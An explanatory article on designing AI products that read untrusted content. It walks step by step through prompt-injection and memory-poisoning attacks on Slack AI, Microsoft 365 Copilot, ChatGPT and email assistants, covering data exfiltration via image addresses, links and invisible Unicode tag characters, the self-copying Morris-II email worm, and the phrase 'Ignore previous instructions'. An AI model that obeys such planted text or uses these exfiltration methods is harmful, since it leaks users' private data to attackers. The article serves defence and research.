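# What the 2024 attacks on language-model products teach about designing AI that reads untrusted content

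## What happened in 2024, and why reading can be dangerous for an AI product

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker places instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the product's developer or user. During 2024, security researchers carried out such attacks on Slack AI, Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude Computer Use and several other products. They wrote a message, an email or a web page, and the attack took effect when the product read it on the victim's behalf, so they did not need the victim's password.

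### How a product assembles what the model reads

An office email assistant, for example, might use a model that can call four functions, known as tools. These read the inbox, search the company's shared files, open web pages and send mail. The assistant is an agent because the model chooses which tools to call and in what order, over as many steps as the task takes.

Suppose an employee asks what is still open with a flooring supplier. Ordinary program code gathers the material for the answer. Everything the model gets to read for that one answer is its context:

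| Part of the context | Example | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer instructions | The assistant's role, its tools, rules on tone | The product team |
| User request | The question about the supplier | The employee |
| Emails | The supplier's last five messages | Anyone who knows the address |
| Shared files | A price list, a draft contract | Any colleague, or an outsider whose file a colleague saved |
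| Web pages | The supplier's delivery terms | Whoever runs the site or can post on it |

Untrusted content is any text, image or file that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered, including emails and web pages. Most of it is harmless, but it is called untrusted because the product team cannot vouch for the author.

The code then joins the parts end to end and turns them into tokens, short fragments of text in numerical form. The model receives a single sequence, calculates a likely next token, appends it and repeats. Developers mark the parts with headings or tags, but these are tokens too. They also train models to give the developer's part more weight, but this is a learned tendency that no code enforces. A sentence from the supplier's email can influence the next token in the same way as a sentence from the developer. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band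 Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which current models did not keep a usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor further training reliably gave them one.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody wants instructions and content to be completely separate. An employee may tell the assistant to do whatever Priya asks in her last email, and then the model should follow the email's text. The request determines which sentences have that authority, but the token sequence doesn't reliably mark them.

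### Prompt injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The idea became public in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was instructed to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning, ahead of the text, that the text might contain tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) gave the attack its name. He pointed out that developers were already building software on OpenAI's paid interface to GPT-3 by adding a user's words to a fixed prompt, which made the trick a security hole. Three days after his post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Strangers soon got it to announce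 that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

Prompt injection is getting a model to follow instructions that neither the developer nor the user gave, by placing them in its context. In these early cases the attacker wrote straight to the bot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described a more troubling attack, in which the attacker never uses the product but leaves text where it will later fetch it. They named this indirect prompt injection, and its victim is the user. They tried it on Bing Chat in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where text hidden from the user on the open page steered the chatbot's answers. They also foresaw attacks on assistants that read mail, look up personal data and send mail in response. Such an assistant could spread the planted text to new victims, like a computer worm.

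A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make a model break its developer's rules, for instance by wrapping a forbidden question in a fictional scene. It can use tricks similar to those in indirect injection, but the usual worry is what the model will say. In indirect injection, the user has done nothing wrong, and the worry is what the product can do with that user's access.

The difference matters to a product team because an injected instruction need not look harmful. Office workers routinely write sentences like "Send this file to that address." Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it, so a filter that looks for dangerous subjects won't catch it. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat injection into an agent with tools as a problem of authorization, meaning who may give which orders, and use the word "content" only for chatbots that say something bad.

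### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Security engineers have seen a similar problem with SQL, the language most websites use to query their databases. For years, programmers built queries the way developers later built prompts, by joining strings. A login page would paste the name a visitor typed into a query. A visitor who typed a quotation mark followed by a command could end the name early and make the database run the command, which might delete or copy a table.

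Parameterised queries solved this problem. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database fixes the query's structure before filling in the text, so nothing in the text can become a command. This works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell whether each symbol belongs to an instruction or a value.

In his first post, Willison hoped for an equivalent, an interface with one slot for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a model with separate slots, but injections in the data slot still worked on it. Goodside suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, as in code, and Brian Mastenbrook found a text that got around them. Within four days, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April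 2023, he added a note to the original post calling the two-slot remedy extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architecture of then-current models.

His difficulty was that natural language has no grammar that separates commands from information. "The invoice should go to the new account" may be a report, a request or an order, and the wording alone does not show which. Narisetty and colleagues compare prompt injection with older attacks in which data turned into commands: buffer overflows, SQL injection, and cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser. Engineers controlled each of these by changing the structure of the system, not by getting better at recognizing malicious input. The comparison lists the fix for prompt injection as "open".

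The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, has published the fullest official statement of the problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, who signs as David C, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix. He reasons that in SQL injection the machine processes data and instructions differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, whereas a language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Detecting injections, training models to rank instructions and marking text as data are all attempts to impose that distinction on the model. They can lower the risk, but there is a good chance that they will never remove it.

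David C also compares a language model to a "confused deputy", an old term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on his behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he writes that a language model is "inherently confusable", so he recommends limiting how often it goes wrong and how much harm follows. A team should therefore ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the product's tools. If the risk that remains after every precaution is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong technology. He also recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL but few were protected against it, and he fears a similar wave of breaches from hurried AI products.

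This argument is based on how present models work, and David C hedges it accordingly. It leaves open whether a future design could keep instructions and data apart. The history of SQL is still relevant, because structure worked better there than trying to recognize attacks. David C and Narisetty and colleagues want structure here too, but they would put it in ordinary code around the model, where a rule can hold regardless of what the model has read.

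### The cases of 2024

By 2024 the products had access to private data and useful tools, so the demonstrated attacks became more serious. Three come from Johann Rehberger's security blog, Embrace The Red: *Microsoft Copilot*, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* and *ZombAIs*. PromptArmor, a company that checks the AI features of other firms' software, published the Slack case in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*. Michael Bargury showed attacks on Microsoft's Copilot at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences. Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* and Petri's *How Hackers Could Exploit Microsoft Copilot's Vulnerabilities for Cyberattacks* both describe them. Martin and Yeung (2024) tested Google's office assistant for the security firm HiddenLayer and reported the results in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability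 Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*. Willison (2024) recorded a flaw in a programming assistant in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, and Wikipedia summarises The Guardian's test of ChatGPT's search feature.

| Made public in 2024 | Product | Where the text came in | What the attacker gained | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | GitHub Copilot Chat | Code that the assistant could see | Private data, carried out in the address of an image | Willison |
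| August | Microsoft Copilot | Hidden text in an email | Data from the victim's account; in another demonstration, altered bank details | Willison; Petri |
| August | Slack AI | A message in a public channel | A secret from a private channel, once the user clicked a link | PromptArmor |
| August | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email or shared document | Contents of other emails, including login codes, once the user clicked a link | Embrace The Red |
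| September | ChatGPT app for macOS | A web page or document | Everything the user typed and read from then on, in later conversations too | Embrace The Red |
| September | Gemini for Workspace | Emails and documents | Misleading answers, including phishing messages | Martin and Yeung |
| October | Claude Computer Use | A web page | Remote control of the computer the agent was using | Embrace The Red |
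| December | ChatGPT search | Hidden text on a web page | A favourable summary in spite of bad reviews | Wikipedia |

All eight were demonstrations, seven by researchers and one by journalists. Rehberger calls the Claude attack an educational demo of a beta feature, and Anthropic's documentation warned of the risk. Slack (2024) said that only someone with an account in the same workspace could exploit its flaw, and only "under very limited and specific circumstances".

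No public account names a victim of a real attack by any of these routes. Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data, and Google said the same about Gemini, according to SC Media's *Google Gemini bugs enable prompt leaks injection via Workspace plugin*. These assurances are worth something, but less than they seem, because a successful attack may leave little evidence. In PromptArmor's test, the answer that leaked the secret cited only the victim's private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results.

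In August 2024, Kaspersky's *Indirect prompt injection* reported that people were hiding instructions for chatbots in real websites and documents, though the company found no serious destructive action by a chatbot as a result. Google's threat researchers later searched an archive of the public web for known attack patterns. They attributed most of what they found to individual site owners running experiments or pranks, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. One page contained commands to delete every file on the reader's machine, but Google thought it was unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, though that percentage doesn't show how large the category was.

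Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* explains that the search covered blogs, forums and comment sections in an archive of two to three billion pages a month, but not social media. The search also couldn't reach inboxes, shared drives or company chat, and most of the 2024 attacks entered through places like these. So nobody can say how common the attack is in the content an email assistant reads. Researchers do keep finding vulnerabilities. In 2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed its third major Copilot flaw of the year, and the United Nations University (UNU) reports that neither Varonis nor Microsoft saw evidence that anyone had used it before the patch.

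### From a planted sentence to a loss

Most of the eight cases went through the same four steps, which are easiest to follow in the office with the email assistant.

1. Text enters. An outsider sends the company an invoice. Its last paragraph, in white type on a white background, contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The model obeys. An employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the invoice goes into the context with everything else, and the model takes the hidden paragraph as part of its task.
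3. It reaches data or tools. The paragraph asks for the payroll file. The model calls the file search, which returns the file because the employee has every right to open it.
4. Something leaves or changes. The model mails the file to an address in the invoice.

The Slack case and both of Rehberger's data thefts ended in exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it. Other attacks end by changing something, as when the web page in the Claude demonstration led the agent to download and start a program. The Guardian's test didn't need the third step, because the hidden text only had to change the answer on the screen to mislead a shopper.

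The loss of the payroll file requires all four steps, so a team can prevent it by blocking any one of them. Some steps are easier to control than others. Whether the model obeys depends on what it learned in training, which nobody can inspect line by line. But fetching a file and sending a message both go through code that the product team wrote and can make as strict as it likes. Blocking one way of sending data out may also leave the earlier steps intact. After OpenAI stopped the leak from the ChatGPT app, a web page could still write false entries into the product's memory, as Embrace The Red noted.

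### How researchers measure attacks

Researchers usually compare defences by attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate means little unless we know which attacks were attempted, so researchers have tested several defences on a common benchmark, *AgentDojo*, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the security company Invariant Labs.

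AgentDojo runs agents in four simulated settings: an office suite with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as forwarding a security code or sending as much money as possible to a stranger. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which makes 629 security cases. The office suite, which is closest to the email assistant, has 40 tasks and 6 goals, so it accounts for 240 of the cases. Slack accounts for 105, travel for 140 and banking for 144.

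In each case, the agent works on the user's task while the attacker's text sits somewhere an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. Fixed code then inspects the mailbox, calendar or bank account to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge.

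They report three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. These figures should be read together, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

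In the first results, from mid-2024, every model completed less than 66 percent of the tasks, even without an attack. Attacks reached their goal against the best agents in under 25 percent of cases, and adding a detector, a separate classifier that labels text as an injection or as harmless, lowered that to 8 percent. More capable models were often easier to attack, because weak models that accepted the planted instructions tended to fail to carry them out properly. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect incompetence. The benchmark has grown since, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of task and goal. The paper also describes a check for incompetence, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request to see whether it can carry it out.

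A success rate per attempt also understates what a patient attacker can achieve. If attempts were independent, someone who sent a hundred different emails past a defence that lets through 1 percent would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attackers also revise their texts, and an attack designed and refined against the specific defence in place is called adaptive. Debenedetti and colleagues made AgentDojo extensible so that others could add adaptive attacks, because they knew it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. Much of the published work has nonetheless tested defences on a fixed set of injections that predate them. Narisetty and colleagues object that the resulting score measures resistance to a known list of texts, and that readers have mistaken it for resistance to attackers.

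## How attacker text gets in and stays

Slack, a workplace chat service, sorts a company's messages into private channels, which only members can read, and public channels, which everyone in the company's workspace can read. Slack AI answers employees' questions using messages from both, including public channels the employee has never joined. In August 2024, PromptArmor showed that an attacker could use this search to steal a secret from a private channel he had no permission to read.

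### The Slack AI attack

The demonstration had five steps:

1. A developer saves an API key, a password that lets one program use another, in a private channel where he is the only member.
2. The attacker, who has an account in the same workspace, creates a public channel with no other members and posts one message there. It tells the model to answer any question about the key with an error notice and a link for logging in again, and to put the key into the link's address.
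3. The developer asks Slack AI for his key. The search finds his own note and the attacker's message, which mentions the same key, and both go into the context.
4. The model follows the attacker's message, so the developer sees the error notice and the link.
5. He clicks on it. His browser requests the address, and the key appears in the log of the attacker's web server.

The attacker doesn't need to know the secret. His message contains a placeholder, which the model replaces with the key it finds in the developer's note. The developer doesn't need to visit the attacker's channel for this to work, and he is unlikely to come across it because Slack shows it to him only if he searches for it.

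Slack AI should cite every message that contributed to an answer, but here it cited only the developer's note. PromptArmor also planted a message that made Slack AI show a phishing link when someone asked for a summary of a manager's messages. This answer did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations varied more or less at random, so a user couldn't rely on them to notice an attack.

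Slack's permissions worked as designed. The developer was allowed to read both messages, and the attacker never opened the private channel. Slack first replied that searching public channels was intended behaviour, which was true but did not address the attack. Access control determines who may read a message, but not what that message may influence once a model reads it alongside others. This hardly matters in an ordinary search, where a stranger's message is only another result, but in Slack AI the same message could change what the product did with the developer's note.

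On 14 August, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drives. PromptArmor had already finished its tests and did not try an attack through files, but thought it highly likely to work. An employee might download a PDF containing instructions in white text and upload it to a channel. The attacker would then not need an account in the workspace, a condition Slack emphasised in its public statement.

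### Who can write where the product reads

A product team can start by listing everything the product reads and who can write to each source. Often, many more people can write to these sources than can log in.

| What the product reads | Who can write there | What the user may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Invisible text, or a message the user never opened |
| Calendar | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | Details of an event that the user knows only by its title |
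| Shared documents | Everyone with editing rights, and the author of any file a colleague uploads | White type, comments, the last pages of a long file |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post a comment or review | Tiny type, notes in the page's code |
| A request already filled in by a link | Whoever made the link | The part of the request after the first few words |

An attacker can get instructions to an assistant through an email's subject line alone. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes an attack on Google's Gemini assistant in which the subject began with a fake marker for the end of the email, so the rest of the subject looked like instructions. When the attack worked, the assistant opened a web address that contained the subject of another email in the user's inbox. The paper also describes attacks through calendar invitations. *The Promptware Kill Chain*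 (2026) recounts how these led the assistant to operate devices in the home and spy on the user through Zoom.

Invisible text works in any of these places if the product extracts the words and drops the styling. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test from August 2026 in which an instruction, hidden in an email with common formatting tricks, took over the summarizer every time. The test used one summarizer with no defences, so it doesn't show how a protected product would do.

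Connecting another data source to an assistant adds another group of people who could write text the assistant reads. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from, and that an attack may work without the user typing anything.

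### Ten injections on live websites

In April 2026 the security firm Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten examples from the public web. Sewani found them by searching for stock phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". Two were meant to obtain money. One of these gave a PayPal link and an amount of $5,000, and the other led to a donation page. Another example was meant to obtain a secret API key, one to delete what seems to be a backup folder, and one to make the model visit the site's administration page. Two were meant to make the model refuse to discuss the page, and two advertised the site or its author. Sewani thinks the remaining example may be a probe to find out which products obey such text.

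On nine of the ten pages, visitors would not see the text. Four pages had it in comments in their code, four had it hidden by styling, and one had it in the metadata meant for search engines. A product that passes on only what a browser visibly displays would have dropped those nine texts but kept the command to delete the folder, which was visible.

Sewani does not report any of these succeeding or being tested against a product, but still calls the PayPal text "weaponized" because the amount, link and steps are exact. These details show what whoever wrote it wanted, but not whether an agent ever paid. Other examples are milder, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* points out. One is a request for a poem about corn. The page with the API key request also contains an instruction to the model not to reveal "the flag",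 the usual word for the hidden prize in a hacking competition, so it may be part of a puzzle.

Most of the early hits in Google's larger scan, published the same week, came from research papers, teaching material and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. After Gemini and human reviewers removed these, SecurityWeek reports, the remaining hits included pranks, malicious attacks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine optimisation and helpful guidance for agents. Both searches relied on known phrases or patterns, so they would probably miss an attacker's instruction written in ordinary office language.

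### How one page can affect every later conversation

The attacker's message in Slack could take effect again each time a search retrieved it. *The Promptware Kill Chain* calls this retrieval-dependent persistence. Persistence can also be retrieval-independent, meaning the planted text comes back whatever the user asks. ChatGPT's memory feature made this possible in 2024.

ChatGPT's memory feature lets the model save notes about the user with a memory tool. ChatGPT then adds these notes to the context of each new conversation. Rehberger first showed on his blog, Embrace The Red, that a web page could get ChatGPT to save false notes. In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a more serious version. When the user asked ChatGPT about a page, text on the page got the model to save an instruction to send the attacker everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered. The model followed this instruction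 in later conversations too, because the saved note was in their context. It sent the data by putting it in the address of an invisible image.

In July his planted text stopped working, and he found another wording that worked. In September OpenAI fixed the Mac app so that attackers could no longer send the data out through the image. Web pages could still write to the memory, so an attacker could still plant a false fact that would mislead the user months later.

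This gives the attacker an advantage that a normal injection lacks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that an ordinary injection has to be in the context every time it is to work, whereas memory poisoning, the planting of false or hostile entries in a product's long-term memory, requires only one successful write. The paper identifies four ways in which agents write to memory:

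- The model carries out an instruction to remember something.
- The developer's standing instructions tell the model to save useful facts as it works.
- The software condenses a long conversation into a summary.
- The agent turns its experience of a task into a procedure for the next one.

Only the first looks like a request to remember, so a team that checks only for such requests will miss the other three. The stored entry may also look quite different from the planted text. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the software often summarises or rewrites what it saves, and that the attack still succeeds as long as the meaning is preserved.

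Ordinary businesses have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to influence an assistant's memory. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant received this as the user's own request, although the user hadn't written it.

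Every case involved a real company, and some used a free software package that adds such buttons to a site. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported in Copilot. It does not identify any user who received a biased recommendation because of one of these links. Still, these cases are the clearest evidence so far that people other than researchers plant text to reach later conversations.

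### An email that copies itself

An email assistant can keep attacker text even if it has no memory feature, because it stores incoming mail and uses it to write replies. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024) that such an assistant can pass the text on to other people's assistants. They tested their worm, Morris-II, only on an assistant they had built themselves, to avoid releasing it.

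The email assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common way to give a model material from a large collection. The software turns each stored email into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user wants to answer a message, the software does the same with that message and gives the model the stored emails whose numbers are most similar.

The attacker's email starts with a harmless paragraph, followed by instructions for the model to write a normal reply, copy the instructions into it, and add private details from the other emails in the context. If the user sends the reply, the recipient's assistant stores it and may later follow the same instructions.

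Cohen and colleagues took 100 emails from each of 20 Enron employees, whose mail became public after the company collapsed. They added the worm to each mailbox and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 emails. With 20 stored emails in the context, about 20 percent of the replies and expanded drafts leaked data and also contained a copy of the worm. The rate was lower when the model wrote a new email from a subject line alone, because the software retrieved the worm less often.

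The worm's first paragraph strongly affected how often the assistant retrieved it. When the assistant fetched 70 percent of the mailbox, a worm that began with Wikipedia's introduction to Enron was among the results 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 19.5 percent for one that began with a greeting. An attacker only needs to know where the victim works to get this advantage.

A second experiment passed the worm through 20 mailboxes in a row. The researchers always put the worm in the model's context, so the results measure copying and leaking but not retrieval. Both worked more than 90 percent of the time up to the eleventh mailbox, then fell to between 40 and 80 percent by the twentieth, depending on how many emails the model received. With ten emails in the context, the rate stayed near 100 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and dropped to 64 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

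If one email in five is infected, a user who sends ten AI-written emails to ten colleagues would infect two of them on average. That would be enough for the worm to spread, but only if the colleagues use a similar assistant and the user sends the drafts without reading them. The private details are visible at the end of the reply, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a person could notice them. The worm cannot change the address, so the details go to the user's correspondents. The attacker can embarrass people this way but does not receive their data.

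The paper calls the worm "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link, but the application must still store, retrieve and process the email automatically. It adds that the study showed that such a worm is feasible but did not record one spreading on public email systems. *Invitation Is All You Need!* outlines a more dangerous version for Gemini, which would send stolen contacts to the attacker's server and then email those contacts. The researchers demonstrated stealing email data but not spreading the worm.

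Cohen and colleagues also built a check that detects the worm by looking in each new email for long passages copied from the stored emails the model had read. In their main test, it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless emails. They did not test it against adaptive attacks, and an attacker could try to have the model reword the instructions as it copies them.

### What a 2026 study measured about false memories

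Rehberger showed that memory poisoning was possible in one product. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often it works in six recent models. They hid instructions in realistic documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, and paired them with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 were about the user's preferences or beliefs, such as a favourite brand, and 200 were about actions the assistant should take later, such as uploading every exported file to a certain address.

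The attacker controls only the document and cannot see the user's memories or the later conversation. The researchers used one model to write candidate attack texts and another to criticise the ones that failed, until they had a template that worked with many documents and false memories.

For the attack to succeed, the product has to save the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation and act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these three steps separately. The table gives their results for assistants that save memories with a tool, as ChatGPT does. The last column covers later tasks related to the memory and counts only cases in which the memory had reached the context.

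| Model | Saved a false preference | Saved a false instruction for later actions | Acted on such an instruction once it was in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved false instructions to memory, but it acted on 60 percent of those that reached its context. A model that rejects a claim in a document may accept the same claim when it appears among the user's memories.

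The topic of the later conversation mattered just as much. A separate model retrieved memories, and it selected the false one in 90 to 98 percent of conversations on a related subject but in only 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones. With all the stages combined, false preferences changed the assistant's behaviour in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of related conversations, depending on the model, and false instructions did so in 3.0 to 66.0 percent. No model exceeded 5 percent in unrelated conversations. A false memory about invoices can therefore go unused for weeks until the user asks about an invoice.

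The researchers also tried some of the attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did in 22 of 25. The problem therefore exists in real products, but these are not general success rates, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory.

The surrounding software had a large effect on how often the model saved false preferences. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every one when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool the way ChatGPT does, and fewer when they copied how Claude or Gemini does it. A team that cannot retrain its model can still change how its software presents documents and the memory tool.

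Warnings in the developer's instructions gave uneven protection. After a simple warning not to save memories from documents, GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6 percent of the false preferences. A warning that software had refined over many rounds cut this to 1.2 percent, but an adaptive attack raised it to 15.2 percent. The same attack raised Kimi K2.6's rate from 6.2 to 64.6 percent, while the rates for Claude and Gemini stayed at zero.

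### Rules for retrieval and memory

A product that searches on a user's behalf should consider who wrote each item as well as who may read it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an email assistant could store only mail from known senders, or only mail the user has sent or answered. PromptArmor's demonstration would have failed if Slack AI had left out public channels the user had never joined. Such limits reduce what the assistant can find, and some employees want company-wide search because they don't know who has the answer. A compromise is to search widely for ordinary questions and narrowly when the results include secrets or private messages. For files, the rule has to depend on who wrote the file, since a trusted colleague may upload a stranger's PDF.

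The product should also show every source that went into the context. The code that runs the search has this list and can display it without relying on the model to choose citations. The list would have shown the developer an unfamiliar channel beside the answer and given investigators a place to start, though it would not have stopped him from clicking the link.

Saving a memory deserves at least as much control as sending an email, because a single entry can affect many later conversations. The safest arrangement is for code to allow a save only when the user has asked for it and the context contains no untrusted content. This is harder in products where a separate program reads finished conversations and decides what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that by the time such a program runs, the product has already taken in the hostile text. Microsoft advises users to review their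 saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. That is sensible, but it depends on the user spotting a false entry that may look like an ordinary preference.

Each memory a product stores needs a record of where it came from. Products can lose this information within a single long task. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the programming agents Claude Code and Codex. The software inserted every summary as a message from the user. Anything an attacker had written into a document could then reappear as if the user had said it.

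In one example, a user asks a banking agent about his spending in March. The agent reads a transaction that contains an instruction to pay the attacker. A security program that sets permissions based on the user's request blocks the payment, because a question about spending doesn't require one. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. At the next request, the security program treats the summary as the user's words and permits the payment.

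Better summaries would only partly help. The summarising models Fei and colleagues tested often flagged planted instructions, but rarely flagged a false account number that an attacker wrote as plain information. The researchers prove that a system which sees only text can treat a forged record differently from a genuine one only as far as the two texts differ, so it cannot detect a forgery that copies the form of a genuine record exactly.

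The remedy is to authenticate the user's messages when they arrive and keep them word for word outside the summary. The agent still reads the summary, but the security program reads only the user's messages. In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs with this change, none of the attacker's actions went through while the agent was reading the summary. In long-term memory, a provenance label can similarly prevent text from a web page from being mistaken for something the user said. The label also makes cleanup easier, because a team that discovers a hostile page can find and delete every memory that came from it.

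## How private data gets out

In the Slack AI attack, the key reached the attacker only when the developer clicked the link. An injection breaches confidentiality only when private data leaves the system, though it can do other harm before then, such as making the model give a false answer or delete a file.

Ordinary code can control this step, because the model only produces text. Another program has to load the image, open the page, send the email or save the calendar entry, and that program can check the destination against a list before any data leaves.

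An attacker can steal private data when an AI system has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out. Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

### Four exits

Private data can leak through a web address. When a browser requests a page, it sends the site the full address, and sites commonly log these addresses. Whoever runs the site can then read any data added to the end. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that this leak can happen in the background, even if the model's chat replies contain nothing sensitive.

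Images are the most convenient way for an attacker to get private data out. Many chat products let the model format its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. To show a picture, the model writes the picture's address, and the user's app immediately fetches the picture from there. An injected instruction can make the model write an address on the attacker's server with private data at the end, so the app sends the data to the attacker when it fetches the picture. The user doesn't have to click, and the picture can be invisible. Rehberger reported this flaw in ChatGPT in April 2023, and researchers have since found it in dozens of other products.

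A link works the same way but normally needs a click. Some messaging apps remove that need by fetching every link in a message to show a preview. PromptArmor warns that a preview makes the same type of request as a click, so an agent that answers in Telegram or Slack may leak data as soon as its reply appears. Willison (2024) noted that developers can turn off previews for the messages their own app posts to Slack.

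An agent with a browsing tool can itself make the request that sends private data out. The request may come from the vendor's servers, where the security staff at the user's company cannot see it. The agent may not even need to submit a form. OpenAI's browser agent Operator usually asked the user before submitting one, so Rehberger built a page that sent off the text as Operator typed it, and obtained a private email address.

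The last way private data gets out is that the agent writes it somewhere the attacker can read, so the attacker doesn't need his own server. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner planted a request in the public issue list of a GitHub project. When the project's owner asked his agent to look at the issues, the agent proposed a change to the public project that listed the names of his private projects.

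### The Microsoft 365 Copilot attack

Rehberger's 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used a link. Microsoft had already closed the image exit the year before, after he reported it in Bing Chat. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for Copilot. A shared document would also work.
2. The user asks Copilot about the email. Copilot follows the instructions and searches the mailbox for another message, such as one with a login code for Slack. It does not ask the user before searching.
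3. Copilot copies that message into a link, using characters that the user cannot see.
4. The user clicks on what looks like an ordinary link. The browser sends the whole address, and the attacker decodes the message from it.

The third step relies on "tag" characters in Unicode, the standard that gives every character in computer text a number. Tag characters mirror the ordinary letters and digits, but most programs do not display them. The attacker's email included a short example of text written in these characters, which helped Copilot copy the method.

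On 17 January 2024, Rehberger first reported only the invisible characters, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. In February he demonstrated the whole chain by stealing sales figures, and Microsoft opened a case. The invisible characters had looked minor because they do harm only when combined with a planted email, an automatic search and a link.

He made three recommendations, which Embrace The Red lists. Each would have cut the chain at a different place:

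- Copilot should not display or interpret tag characters. The stolen text would then have been visible in the link, or the attacker would have needed another encoding that left an odd string there. The user might have noticed, but could still have clicked.
- Copilot should not call tools automatically. It could then not have fetched the login code without the user's approval. The attacker could still have stolen whatever was already in the context, such as the rest of the conversation.
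- Copilot should ideally not display clickable links at all. The login code would then have stayed on the user's own screen.

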